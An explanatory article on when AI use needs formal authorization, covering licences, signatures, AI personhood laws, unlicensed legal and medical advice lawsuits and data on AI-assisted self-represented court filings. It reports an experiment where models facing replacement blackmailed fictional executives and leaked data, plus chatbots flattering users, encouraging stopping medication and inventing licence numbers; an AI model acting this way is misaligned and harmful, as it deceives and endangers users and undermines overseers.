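# What people can do with AI informally, and what still requires formal authorization

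## Advice, action and the person who answers for it

People mostly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots without asking anyone's permission. They ask a question, read the answer and decide for themselves what to do with it. Permission matters when other people have to rely on an act, as when a pharmacist hands over a drug, a court accepts a filing or a bank moves money. Somebody then usually wants to know who is acting and whether that person is entitled to do so.

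When a patient in the United States runs out of blood-pressure medicine and has no refills left, a chatbot can explain how the drug works, list what a doctor would ask before renewing it (recent readings, side effects, other medicines) and draft the request to the clinic. The patient needs no licence to read any of this, and nobody has to approve the chatbot's answer, except where laws regulate advice itself. But a pharmacist cannot dispense the medicine on the basis of that draft. Under the U.S. Code, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on a licensed practitioner's written or oral prescription, or as a refill that the prescriber has authorized. The rule covers, among others, drugs that are unsafe to use without such a practitioner's supervision because of their potential for harm or the way patients have to use them.

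### Advice and action

The patient who reads the explanation, edits the draft and sends it is using AI for advice, because the system informs the patient and the patient acts. If the clinic had connected the chatbot to its prescribing software, so that the draft went to the pharmacy as an order without anyone looking at it, that would be action. The distinction depends on whether a person decides anything between the output and its effect, regardless of the output's quality.

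The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes reforms to the law of England and Wales, includes examples of both advice and action. In one, an AI system advises a clinician by reading a medical scan and proposing a diagnosis and perhaps a treatment plan, which the clinician reviews and amends before the patient hears anything. In another, a person asks an AI agent (an AI system that can carry out steps in other systems as well as produce text) to arrange a holiday. The agent picks a destination, then starts taking action when it books flights and a hotel through a web browser and puts the boarding passes in a digital wallet.

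A company's customer-service chatbot is harder to classify because the same answer can be both advice and action, depending on whose act is in question. An answer that serves as advice to the customer is also a statement in the company's name that no employee decided to make, so for the company it counts as action.

Human approval can also become a formality. The Law Commission describes how operators of a reliable automated system tend to stop monitoring it closely and to trust it over other sources of information. A manager who approves every recommendation unread is in practice letting the system decide, even if nothing has changed on paper. Legislators and judges often separate advice from action with the word "solely" or something close to it. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a release from the California governor's office, the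 state's new laws prohibit employers from relying solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss workers. UK data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to object to decisions based solely on automated processing. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case that the Law Commission discusses, the state's supreme court upheld a sentence even though the judge had consulted an algorithm's estimate of the offender's risk of reoffending, partly because the estimate had not been the only factor. The word "solely" does not specify how much the person must contribute to the decision.

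Most use of AI for advice is informal, meaning that a person picks up the tool on their own initiative, without permission from a regulator, employer or platform. But an employer can forbid staff to paste customer files into a chatbot, and then even getting advice on those files needs permission. Some action can be informal too, such as letting a program sort one's own e-mail into folders, which concerns nobody else.

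### Five gates

Action that does concern other people usually meets a check on who is acting, and five kinds of check are common. A signature, usually called sign-off in offices, shows that a named person approves a piece of work and takes responsibility for it. A licence is permission from a state or professional regulator to perform reserved acts, such as prescribing, which the law allows only licensed or authorized people to do. A system credential is whatever software checks before it lets someone act, such as a password or security token. Payment authority is the right to spend from an account. Physical access includes getting through doors, holding keys and having hands to do the task.

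| Gate | Who checks | When | In the blood-pressure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The recipient; later, if something goes wrong, a court or regulator | On receipt for its presence, afterwards (if ever) for what stands above it | The prescriber approves the order by name |
| Licence | A professional regulator, then anyone who relies on it | Before the holder starts to practise, and again at the reserved act | The pharmacist needs an order from a licensed prescriber |
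| System credential | Software, under rules that the system's owner sets | At login, and often again at each request | The prescriber logs in to the prescribing software |
| Payment authority | The bank or card issuer | As the payment goes through | The patient or an insurer pays |
| Physical access | Whoever controls the place or the object | When someone reaches for it | The pharmacist takes the tablets from the shelf and hands them over |

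For AI, the timing of a check matters as much as the check itself. Credential checks, payment requirements and locked doors can stop an act while it is under way. But a password check only compares what was entered with a stored record, so an AI agent that has a doctor's password gets in unless the system's owner has added a test for automated users.

A doctor cannot lend a medical licence to someone else, because it is issued to a named person whom a regulator has assessed. A pharmacist who asks for a licensed prescriber is asking for that person.

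Signatures are the least restrictive of the five at the time of the act. The recipient sees the name but seldom learns who or what wrote the text. A signature lets almost any text through, but it settles in advance who will answer for it. The Law Commission points to lawyers in many jurisdictions who filed AI-written documents that cited non-existent cases. The courts received those documents like any others, and the lawyers faced the consequences later. They had almost certainly breached their professional duties and might also face negligence claims or even proceedings for contempt of court.

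Lack of physical access can be the only thing that limits an AI system. AlphaGo, which defeated professional players of the board game Go, chose every move itself, but as the Law Commission notes, it could not move the pieces, so a person had to move them.

### Why somebody has to answer

Licences and signatures both depend on someone who can lose something. The legal concept behind this is legal personality, which the Law Commission describes as a bundle of rights and obligations, such as owning property, making contracts, and suing or being sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have it, and legal systems have extended forms of it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, but AI systems do not have it. Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, and striking one off a regulator's register would punish nobody. This is why people look for an accountable human, the person who answers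 legally or professionally for an act, whoever or whatever prepared it. Often a company answers as well, or instead.

Air Canada had to answer for what its chatbot told a customer, even though the chatbot only gave information. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after their grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Employees then refused because the airline did not allow retroactive applications. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed the $880 difference before a tribunal in British Columbia, which decided the case in February 2024. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". According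 to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on Barry Sookman's blog, the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer.

Several American states have put the same position into law, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water, weather, plants and several other things. Tennessee followed in April 2026 by excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type from the word "person" in its code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Sponsors of such bills mostly want to keep people and companies from shifting blame to AI. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching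 personhood status* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard compares AI to a hammer and worries that a company with self-driving cars could blame a crash on the technology. An Ohio sponsor wants to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky may see a similar bill on criminal liability.

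Tony Rost criticizes these laws in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He counts at least nine states that have passed or considered one, and objects that none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for review as the science of AI consciousness develops. He agrees that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software, but thinks laws that expired after ten years would serve that aim equally well. The disagreement is about the future, because the statutes change little now. AI did not have personhood before they passed.

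The Law Commission gives some reasons for granting AI systems legal personhood. Personhood would fill gaps where no one else is liable, and it might encourage innovation by separating developers from the liabilities of their systems. That separation is also the main argument against it, because developers could use an AI system to avoid liability themselves. It would also be difficult to give an AI system money of its own, and without that a judgment against it would be worthless. The Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant the change.

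An AI does not need personhood to be permitted to act. In the same year it ruled out AI personhood, Utah's legislature provided for regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that permit the use of AI technology despite a law or rule that might impede it. An AI system that renews prescriptions in the state works under such an arrangement. The Utah Code (2024) defines the "participant" in the contract as a person seeking or holding the agreement, so the permission belongs to whoever signed it, not to the software that does the work.

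English lawyers have reached a similar conclusion without new statutes. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. It does not bind judges, though courts have widely cited the group's earlier statements, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. According to the summary in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), AI cannot be liable, so responsibility has to lie with the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. Careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than makers of general-purpose models. Where an AI system acts autonomously, its developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were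 unforeseeable. A company is more likely to be liable for a chatbot's statements if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, which is roughly what Air Canada did.

When an AI system causes harm, there may be no one who is legally liable. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot that injures an infant although its makers had tested it thoroughly and followed every standard. A court would probably find this kind of harm foreseeable, but makers who had taken all reasonable precautions would have breached no duty, so the family might have no claim in negligence. Criminal liability is even harder to establish, because many offences require knowledge or recklessness. In another of the Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised, and the system learns to make false statements because they increase sales. The company did not know of any particular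 false statement, so a prosecutor would have to prove that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, and might fail.

### Ability, permission and liability

Arguments about what AI "can" do often confuse three questions: whether the system is able to do the task, whether the bank, the pharmacy or the software will let it, and who is liable if it goes wrong. Testers can answer the first. Whoever controls access decides the second, usually before or during the act, and courts and regulators settle the third afterwards.

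The Law Commission mentions evidence that AI outperforms people on some diagnostic tests, but that evidence does not license any AI system to practise. It may, however, change what a licensed professional has a duty to do. According to Freshfields, the taskforce's statement extends professionals' duty of care to their use of AI, and in some circumstances to not using it when a competent peer would have. A doctor could then be liable for failing to use an AI system that is not itself allowed to treat patients.

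Access also does not amount to approval. The Law Commission describes an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic gave 16 AI models access to e-mail and sensitive information inside a fictitious company. When the models received information that the company would replace them, or that its objectives now conflicted with theirs, some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to fictional competitors, even after express instructions not to. Those instructions did not remove the models' access to e-mail.

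The patient with no tablets left can face all three questions in one evening. Suppose the pharmacist refuses, and the patient asks the chatbot whether a relative's leftover blood-pressure pills would do. The answer may be right or wrong, depending on the system's ability and on what the patient thought to mention. Nobody checks for authorization before the patient takes the pills. If they do harm, no prescriber will have approved them for this patient, and a claim against the chatbot's maker would be uncertain. Under the English principles that Freshfields summarizes, the maker of a general-purpose model is a less likely defendant, strict product liability applies mainly to AI inside physical products, and if nobody was at fault, the patient bears the loss.

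## Deciding whether a use needs authorization

The patient who asked a chatbot about a relative's leftover pills faced no checks, but would face several to get a new prescription. People can usually work out beforehand whether a use of AI needs formal authorization, which is permission from a body able to grant it, such as a state, court, bank or employer. Five questions are enough to classify most uses.

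1. Is the user acting for themselves or for someone else? People may generally handle their own affairs, including their own court cases, without a licence. Doing the same for a friend or a client can require one.
2. Does the output take effect without another human decision? If so, the system is taking action, and whoever set it up may need permission for that. Otherwise the person who decides needs whatever permission the act requires.
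3. Does a third party check identity or licence? If so, even a perfect piece of work can fail because it comes from the wrong sender.
4. Whose name is attached? An employee who sends AI-written text in the company's name, for example, needs the company's consent.
5. Is the advice itself regulated? In some places advice on another person's legal or medical problem is a reserved act, even when the advice is correct and comes from a friend.

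People can normally go ahead if they are acting for themselves, decide what to do with the output, do not have to pass a check and use only their own name. Otherwise, the condition they don't meet shows whom to ask. Users already know most of these facts, but they need some legal knowledge to tell whether advice is regulated. The rules differ between professions and countries, and the company that supplies a chatbot may need permission even when the person using it does not.

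### Legal advice in the United States

American states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law. Breaking this rule is called the unauthorized practice of law, and it can happen outside the courtroom. Anyone may explain what a statute provides, but telling one person what to do about their own case can amount to practising law. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) considers an unlicensed friend who advises someone on reopening a settled case in Illinois. He calls this an "open-and-shut case" of unauthorized practice, because the statutes exempt only self-represented litigants (people who conduct their own case without a lawyer).

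The restriction on who may practise law is more recent than the courts. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was already stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its supreme court refused to accept a brief signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent, explaining that the rule protected the litigant from the mistakes of "pretenders". When companies later began to do legal work without lawyers, Illinois added a second statute, in 1917, that bars corporations from providing legal services to customers.

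A lawsuit in federal court in Chicago tests whether these rules apply to the maker of a chatbot. According to the complaint, as Kalish summarizes it, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce two lawsuits with more than 60 filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist. The insurer, Nippon Life, sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, in March 2026. It seeks a declaration that OpenAI broke the Illinois statute, along with $300,000 in compensatory and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer* (2026).

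Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that cannot have the knowledge or intent the claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew about the conversations from monitoring them. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described its models as knowing facts and acting on them.

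Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent when it praises the chatbot's legal help but describes it as a machine that predicts words. But OpenAI's argument about intent addresses two of Nippon's other claims, that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and that it aided an abuse of the legal process. Even if the judge accepts that argument, someone still has to decide whether producing the filings was practising law.

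Nippon's case against OpenAI may not settle that either. Nippon relied on the older Illinois statute, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals, although Kalish considers the 1917 statute the obvious fit for a company. If OpenAI wins, another plaintiff could still try the 1917 statute. Nippon was also the opponent of Dela Torre, who got the help, and the court in 1841 justified the rule as a protection for the person getting help.

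Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) treats the dispute as one about product design. On this view, the line between legal information and unauthorized practice depends on what a system is built to do and to refuse, not on its accuracy or disclaimers, and OpenAI built one that does not refuse. A chatbot that did refuse would probably also turn away many self-represented litigants with reasonable questions about their own cases, and OpenAI says that helping them improves access to justice.

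### The English list

England and Wales start from the opposite position. Anyone may give legal advice, and only a short list of activities needs authorization. The *Legal Services Act 2007* names six, which Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* explains in more detail:

- appearing before a court and examining witnesses (a "right of audience");
- conducting litigation, which includes starting, prosecuting and defending court proceedings;
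- preparing certain documents, mainly those that transfer land or relate to court proceedings;
- preparing the papers on which someone applies for or opposes probate;
- notarial work;
- administering oaths.

The Board, which oversees the regulators of the legal professions, lists legal advice and help resolving disputes among the activities that need no authorization. So in London, the friend whom an Illinois court would stop could use a chatbot to advise on the settlement. If the friend then issued the claim, that would be conducting litigation, which is a criminal offence without authorization or an exemption. A party to the case can do this without authorization, and a court can permit others to do it in particular proceedings.

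The boundaries follow the wording of the list, and the results can look odd. A company selling AI-drafted wills would not be carrying on a reserved activity, because the Act excludes wills from the documents it covers, but one selling AI-drafted house transfers would be, unless it was exempt. According to the explanatory notes to the *Legal Services Act 2007*, the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, can add any legal activity to the list by order. The Board has declined to start a large-scale review, finding no strong case for one, according to Today's Conveyancer's *LSB parks review of reserved legal activities*.

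Pretending to be a barrister is a separate offence under the same Act. The offence covers a person who does so wilfully, so it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that invents a qualification.

### Medical advice and invented licences

The law firm Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) explains that using a protected title, claiming credentials, offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment may be enough to count as practising medicine in many US states. Tools that schedule appointments or provide neutral education carry less legal risk than tools that ask about a patient's symptoms, interpret the answers and recommend something for that patient. A clinician's review may give the company little legal protection if it comes too late or cannot change the recommendation.

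Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character Technologies relies mostly on a chatbot's claim to hold a medical licence. The company runs Character.AI, a website where people chat with fictional characters, and in May 2026 the state asked a court to stop its chatbots from presenting themselves as doctors. The complaint describes a character called Emilie that claimed to be a psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, gave an invented Pennsylvania licence number and offered to carry out assessments. When the state's investigator asked about an assessment for antidepressants, Emilie replied that this was within its "remit as a Doctor", according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. The company says its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers. Holland & Knight calls the lawsuit the first action by a state medical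 board alleging that an AI chatbot practised medicine without authorization.

The problem extends beyond one website. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, tested characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI for the news organization Spotlight PA, and all of them gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. White chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, described one that would behave like a doctor. The test shows that such claims are easy to obtain, but not how many users encounter them without asking for a doctor, or how many believe them.

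Two lawsuits in California go further because they concern advice from a general chatbot. David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor's prescriptions, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). According to his complaint, when he said he would not take a newly prescribed mood stabilizer, ChatGPT told him that he had every right to stop and offered to help him wean himself off it. He also acknowledges in the complaint that ChatGPT urged him at other times to follow his doctor's orders. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly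 Tied To ChatGPT*.

Pennsylvania's case is easier to prove because a licence number is either genuine or false. Legislators have also begun to ban false claims of licensure directly. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025) describes a California law, AB 489, that since January 2026 has barred developers and deployers from implying that an AI tool holds a health care licence. Nevada and Oregon have similar rules for mental health providers and nurses. In March 2026 New York legislators were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. These laws don't settle the two suits against OpenAI if the chatbot never claimed to be a doctor. The plaintiffs in those suits need a court to accept that individual advice from software is the practice of medicine and that the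 company is practising it.

### Software that advises clinicians

States license people, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products, including software that counts as a medical device. A device may need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. In 2016 Congress took some software for clinicians out of the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how it reads the law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions:

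- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a single blood-pressure reading or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
- it enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

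To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the maker state in plain language who the software is for, what data it needs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and on which patients. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because its users have no time to read the explanations. The agency adds that time pressure makes people more likely to over-trust automated suggestions.

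The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the agency still regulates it as a device. Software that recommends pneumonia treatments from clinical guidelines can fall outside the definition of a device, but software that looks for a nodule on a scan is a device.

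The test is based on what the maker intends the software for and whether its design lets a clinician check the reasoning, not on whether clinicians actually check it. A doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it does not turn the program into a device, although the doctor may be held responsible for the result.

Software for patients cannot meet the third condition. The FDA states that software functions that make recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. A program that lists suitable cholesterol drugs may therefore be unregulated when it is for doctors but count as a device when it is for patients. But the guidance leaves existing policies for patient software in place, and under some of them the agency does not enforce its requirements where it considers the risk low. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press in 2026 that the agency had not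 authorized any AI chatbots.

General chatbots fit this scheme badly, because people use them for far more than any one medical purpose. The FDA acknowledged the difficulty in a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. It proposes judging a product by how far it acts on its own, from giving information to prescribing, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive, since some users cannot recognize a wrong answer. It is also considering whether to evaluate such products somewhat as boards evaluate physicians. The paper commits the agency to nothing and is not even draft guidance, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026)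 points out. Hundreds of comments had arrived by November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Therapy

Legislators have limited AI advice most clearly in mental health. Illinois's HB 1806, in force since August 2025, prohibits using AI in therapy to make independent therapeutic decisions or to communicate therapeutically with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan. Manatt Health warns that ambiguities in the law may substantially impair the use of AI in mental health services. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need a client's specific written permission to record or transcribe a session, according to Quartz (2026). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts pastoral counselling, peer-support groups and apps sold only as self-help.

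Nevada's AB 406 imposes a similar ban, extends it to public schools, and prohibits AI systems from representing themselves as mental health providers. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) notes that these laws largely rely on the states' power to license mental health professionals. Colorado also limits how licensed therapists themselves may use AI, and Maine treats an offer of AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that Vermont bars companies from offering mental health services to the public unless a professional provides them or a review board has approved a study. Professionals there may use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law if they first review and approve the services.

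These prohibitions apply to whoever provides or offers the therapy. Someone in Chicago who tells a general chatbot about a divorce does not violate them. The legal position of the chatbot's maker is less certain. It has not advertised therapy, but a long conversation about someone's distress may closely resemble it, and none of the lawsuits described here has tested whether the therapy laws apply to a general chatbot. Newsday (2025) quotes Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the mental health app Earkick, as saying that millions of people use such tools and are "not going back".

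### Eight uses

The table applies the questions to eight uses. The answers are for the United States unless the table lists another country, and they ignore special arrangements such as Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements.

| Use | For whom? | Does a person decide before it takes effect? | Who checks? | Whose name? | Is the advice regulated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks a chatbot to explain a drug and draft a renewal request | The user | Yes, the patient | Nobody, until the clinic reads the request | The patient's | Not for the patient | Informal |
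| An unlicensed friend uses a chatbot to advise someone on reopening a settled case | Someone else | Yes, the person with the case | The court, if they file | The litigant's | In Illinois yes, in England no | Needs a law licence in Illinois; informal in England until the friend conducts the litigation |
| A self-represented litigant files motions that a chatbot wrote | The user | Yes, the litigant | The court | The litigant's | Disputed for the chatbot's maker | The litigant needs no licence; *Nippon Life* asks whether OpenAI did |
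| A shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds | The shop | No | Nobody | The shop's | Usually not | The shop's permission is enough, and the shop answers for mistakes |
| Software gives a doctor treatment options for pneumonia, with the guidelines behind them | A patient | Yes, the doctor | The pharmacist or hospital checks for a licensed prescriber | The doctor's | Yes, but the software is not a device if it meets all four conditions | The doctor needs a licence; the software needs no FDA authorization |
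| Software warns a doctor that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours | A patient | Yes, but in a hurry | The hospital checks the doctor; the FDA oversees the software | The doctor's | Yes, and the software is a device | The doctor needs a licence, and the maker must meet FDA requirements |
| A character on a companion site claims to be a licensed psychiatrist and offers an assessment | A member of the public | Yes, the user | Nobody during the chat | An invented doctor's | Disputed | Pennsylvania alleges unlicensed practice; the company calls it fiction |
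| A company sells AI therapy in Illinois with no therapist involved | Clients | No | The state regulator, afterwards | The company's | Yes | Prohibited |

In both disputed cases, the uncertainty is about the company. Even if Nippon or Pennsylvania wins, Dela Torre still wouldn't need a licence to file her own motions, and a Character.AI user wouldn't need one to ask about antidepressants. But companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse to answer individual legal and medical questions, and people entitled to ask would get fewer answers.

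## Acting for yourself with AI's help

The law lets people do many things for themselves that they may not do for others. A person with no legal or medical training may argue their own case in court, or decide whether to take a painkiller or see a doctor. Licensing rules mostly protect clients and patients from the mistakes of the people they rely on, and someone acting only for themselves has no client or patient to harm. Self-help is therefore the broadest area for informal use of AI, because the user already has permission to act and lacks only knowledge or time, which a chatbot can partly make up for.

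The permission doesn't extend to acting for anyone else. US federal courts generally require a company to have a lawyer, because a company can only act through a person, who would then be representing someone else. The owner of a small incorporated shop may use a chatbot to help her sue in her own name over a broken leg, but she would need a lawyer to sue over the shop's unpaid invoices. Most federal courts also don't let a parent conduct a child's case without a lawyer. In English courts, however, an employee may represent a company at trial if the company has authorized it and the court agrees.

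### Tax returns and appeals

Filing a tax return involves the fewest checks of the common tasks. A chatbot can explain which deductions exist, sort a year's receipts and draft a reply to a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The taxpayer then signs the return under penalty of perjury, and the IRS does not ask who or what did the arithmetic. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court upheld a penalty against a man who blamed his tax software, reasoning that such software is only as good as the information entered.

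If the IRS disputes their tax return, taxpayers may argue their own case, including in the Tax Court, where an officer may also represent a company. A friend who is good with chatbots generally may not represent them before the IRS, which mostly limits that role to lawyers, accountants and enrolled agents (tax advisers it licenses).

Appealing an insurer's refusal takes more help from other people. Most US health plans must give a patient 180 days to ask for reconsideration, and in many cases the patient can then go to an independent reviewer whose decision binds the insurer. A chatbot can compare the refusal letter with the wording of the plan, list the missing evidence and draft the appeal for the patient to sign. But the strongest evidence is usually a statement that the treatment is necessary, which only a doctor can sign.

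People who are denied disability benefits by the Social Security Administration normally have 60 days to appeal. At the hearing, they may speak for themselves or appoint a representative, who doesn't have to be a lawyer. If they lose, they can go to federal court. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that people without lawyers brought 4.0% of these court cases in fiscal 2025, down from an average of 6.4% from 2010 to 2022. The law caps the fees of the representatives who handle most such claims, so claimants can get skilled help cheaply and have less reason to rely on a chatbot.

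### Taking a claim to court

Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal civil cases since the Judiciary Act of 1789. Many people use this right, or its state equivalent, because they have no alternative. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party, and 98% of tenants in New York eviction proceedings in 2013 had no lawyer.

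In federal court, a chatbot can help someone suing without a lawyer identify the relevant statute, draft the complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) and answer the other side's motions. The plaintiff pays a $405 fee or asks the court to waive it, and signs every filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that signature certifies that the claims have a basis in fact and law, just as a lawyer's signature would. Judges read these plaintiffs' filings charitably and often overlook technical defects, but they still dismiss a complaint if the facts it alleges do not make the claim plausible.

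Immigrants suing in Vermont show how people combine AI with a little professional help. When the immigration agency took years to decide routine applications, applicants began asking the federal court there, which is small and fast, to order a decision. Online groups shared instructions, and one guide's author had Microsoft's Copilot write the petition, then paid a lawyer $150 through the freelance site Fiverr to review it. Self-represented filings in the district rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026).

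### The rise in federal filings

Vermont is only a small part of the study by Shah and Levy, doctoral students in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. They used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. They matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record motions, orders and responses, from the 54 of the 94 federal districts that publish full data. Their paper is a working draft that had not been peer reviewed when 404 Media covered it in *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*.

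For almost two decades, about 11% of these cases had a self-represented party. The share then rose by half in two years. The table also shows the results of the authors' check for AI-written text, which covered lawyers' complaints too.

| Period | Share of cases with a self-represented party | Number of such cases | Sampled complaints flagged as AI-written (calendar years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 | about 11% | 23,210 a year on average | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
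| 2023 | 11.4% | 27,370 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 31,478 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 41,490 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | | | 18.0% |

Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of plaintiffs without lawyers almost doubled, from about 19,700 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before generative AI. Shah and Levy also divided 86 case types into two groups by how often people had represented themselves before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in the group where self-representation was already common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and consumer credit, and barely moved in the group that includes patents and product liability.

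To detect AI text, they randomly sampled 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, removed the court's automatic page header and ran the text through Pangram, a commercial detector. They counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram gave any probability above zero that an AI tool had written it. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms cannot explain the later figures unless they became much more common. The sample comes from a public archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents, and it underrepresents people without lawyers. The 18% for 2026 therefore doesn't measure the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI, which could well be higher.

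Courts were taking about as long as before to resolve these cases, but the average case had more docket entries. Before generative AI, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries in the first 180 days after filing. In the second quarter of 2025 they averaged 23.3, a rise of 38%. Because there were also more cases, the total per court was 158% above the earlier average. Entries in cases where both sides had lawyers also rose, by 23%.

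The mix of outcomes changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before generative AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

### How AI-written complaints fare

These averages mix people who used AI with people who didn't. Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab at the University of Miami, tried to separate them in *The New Pro Se* (2026). He first confirmed the overall rise, using about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it. Their share was almost flat before the release, then grew by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

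He then collected the text of 12,842 self-represented complaints from the two groups of cases where the rise was steepest, civil rights and "other statutory". He could not tell who had used AI, so he scored each complaint on three features that other researchers associate with AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored highly, so he used their share as a baseline. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the share with high scores rose 13.9 percentage points above that baseline. Among those on court forms, which leave less room for free writing, it rose 4.3 points.

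The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. They were also more likely to come from someone who had not appeared in the sample before (79.4% against 70.2%), so repeat filers do not account for most of them. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0%.

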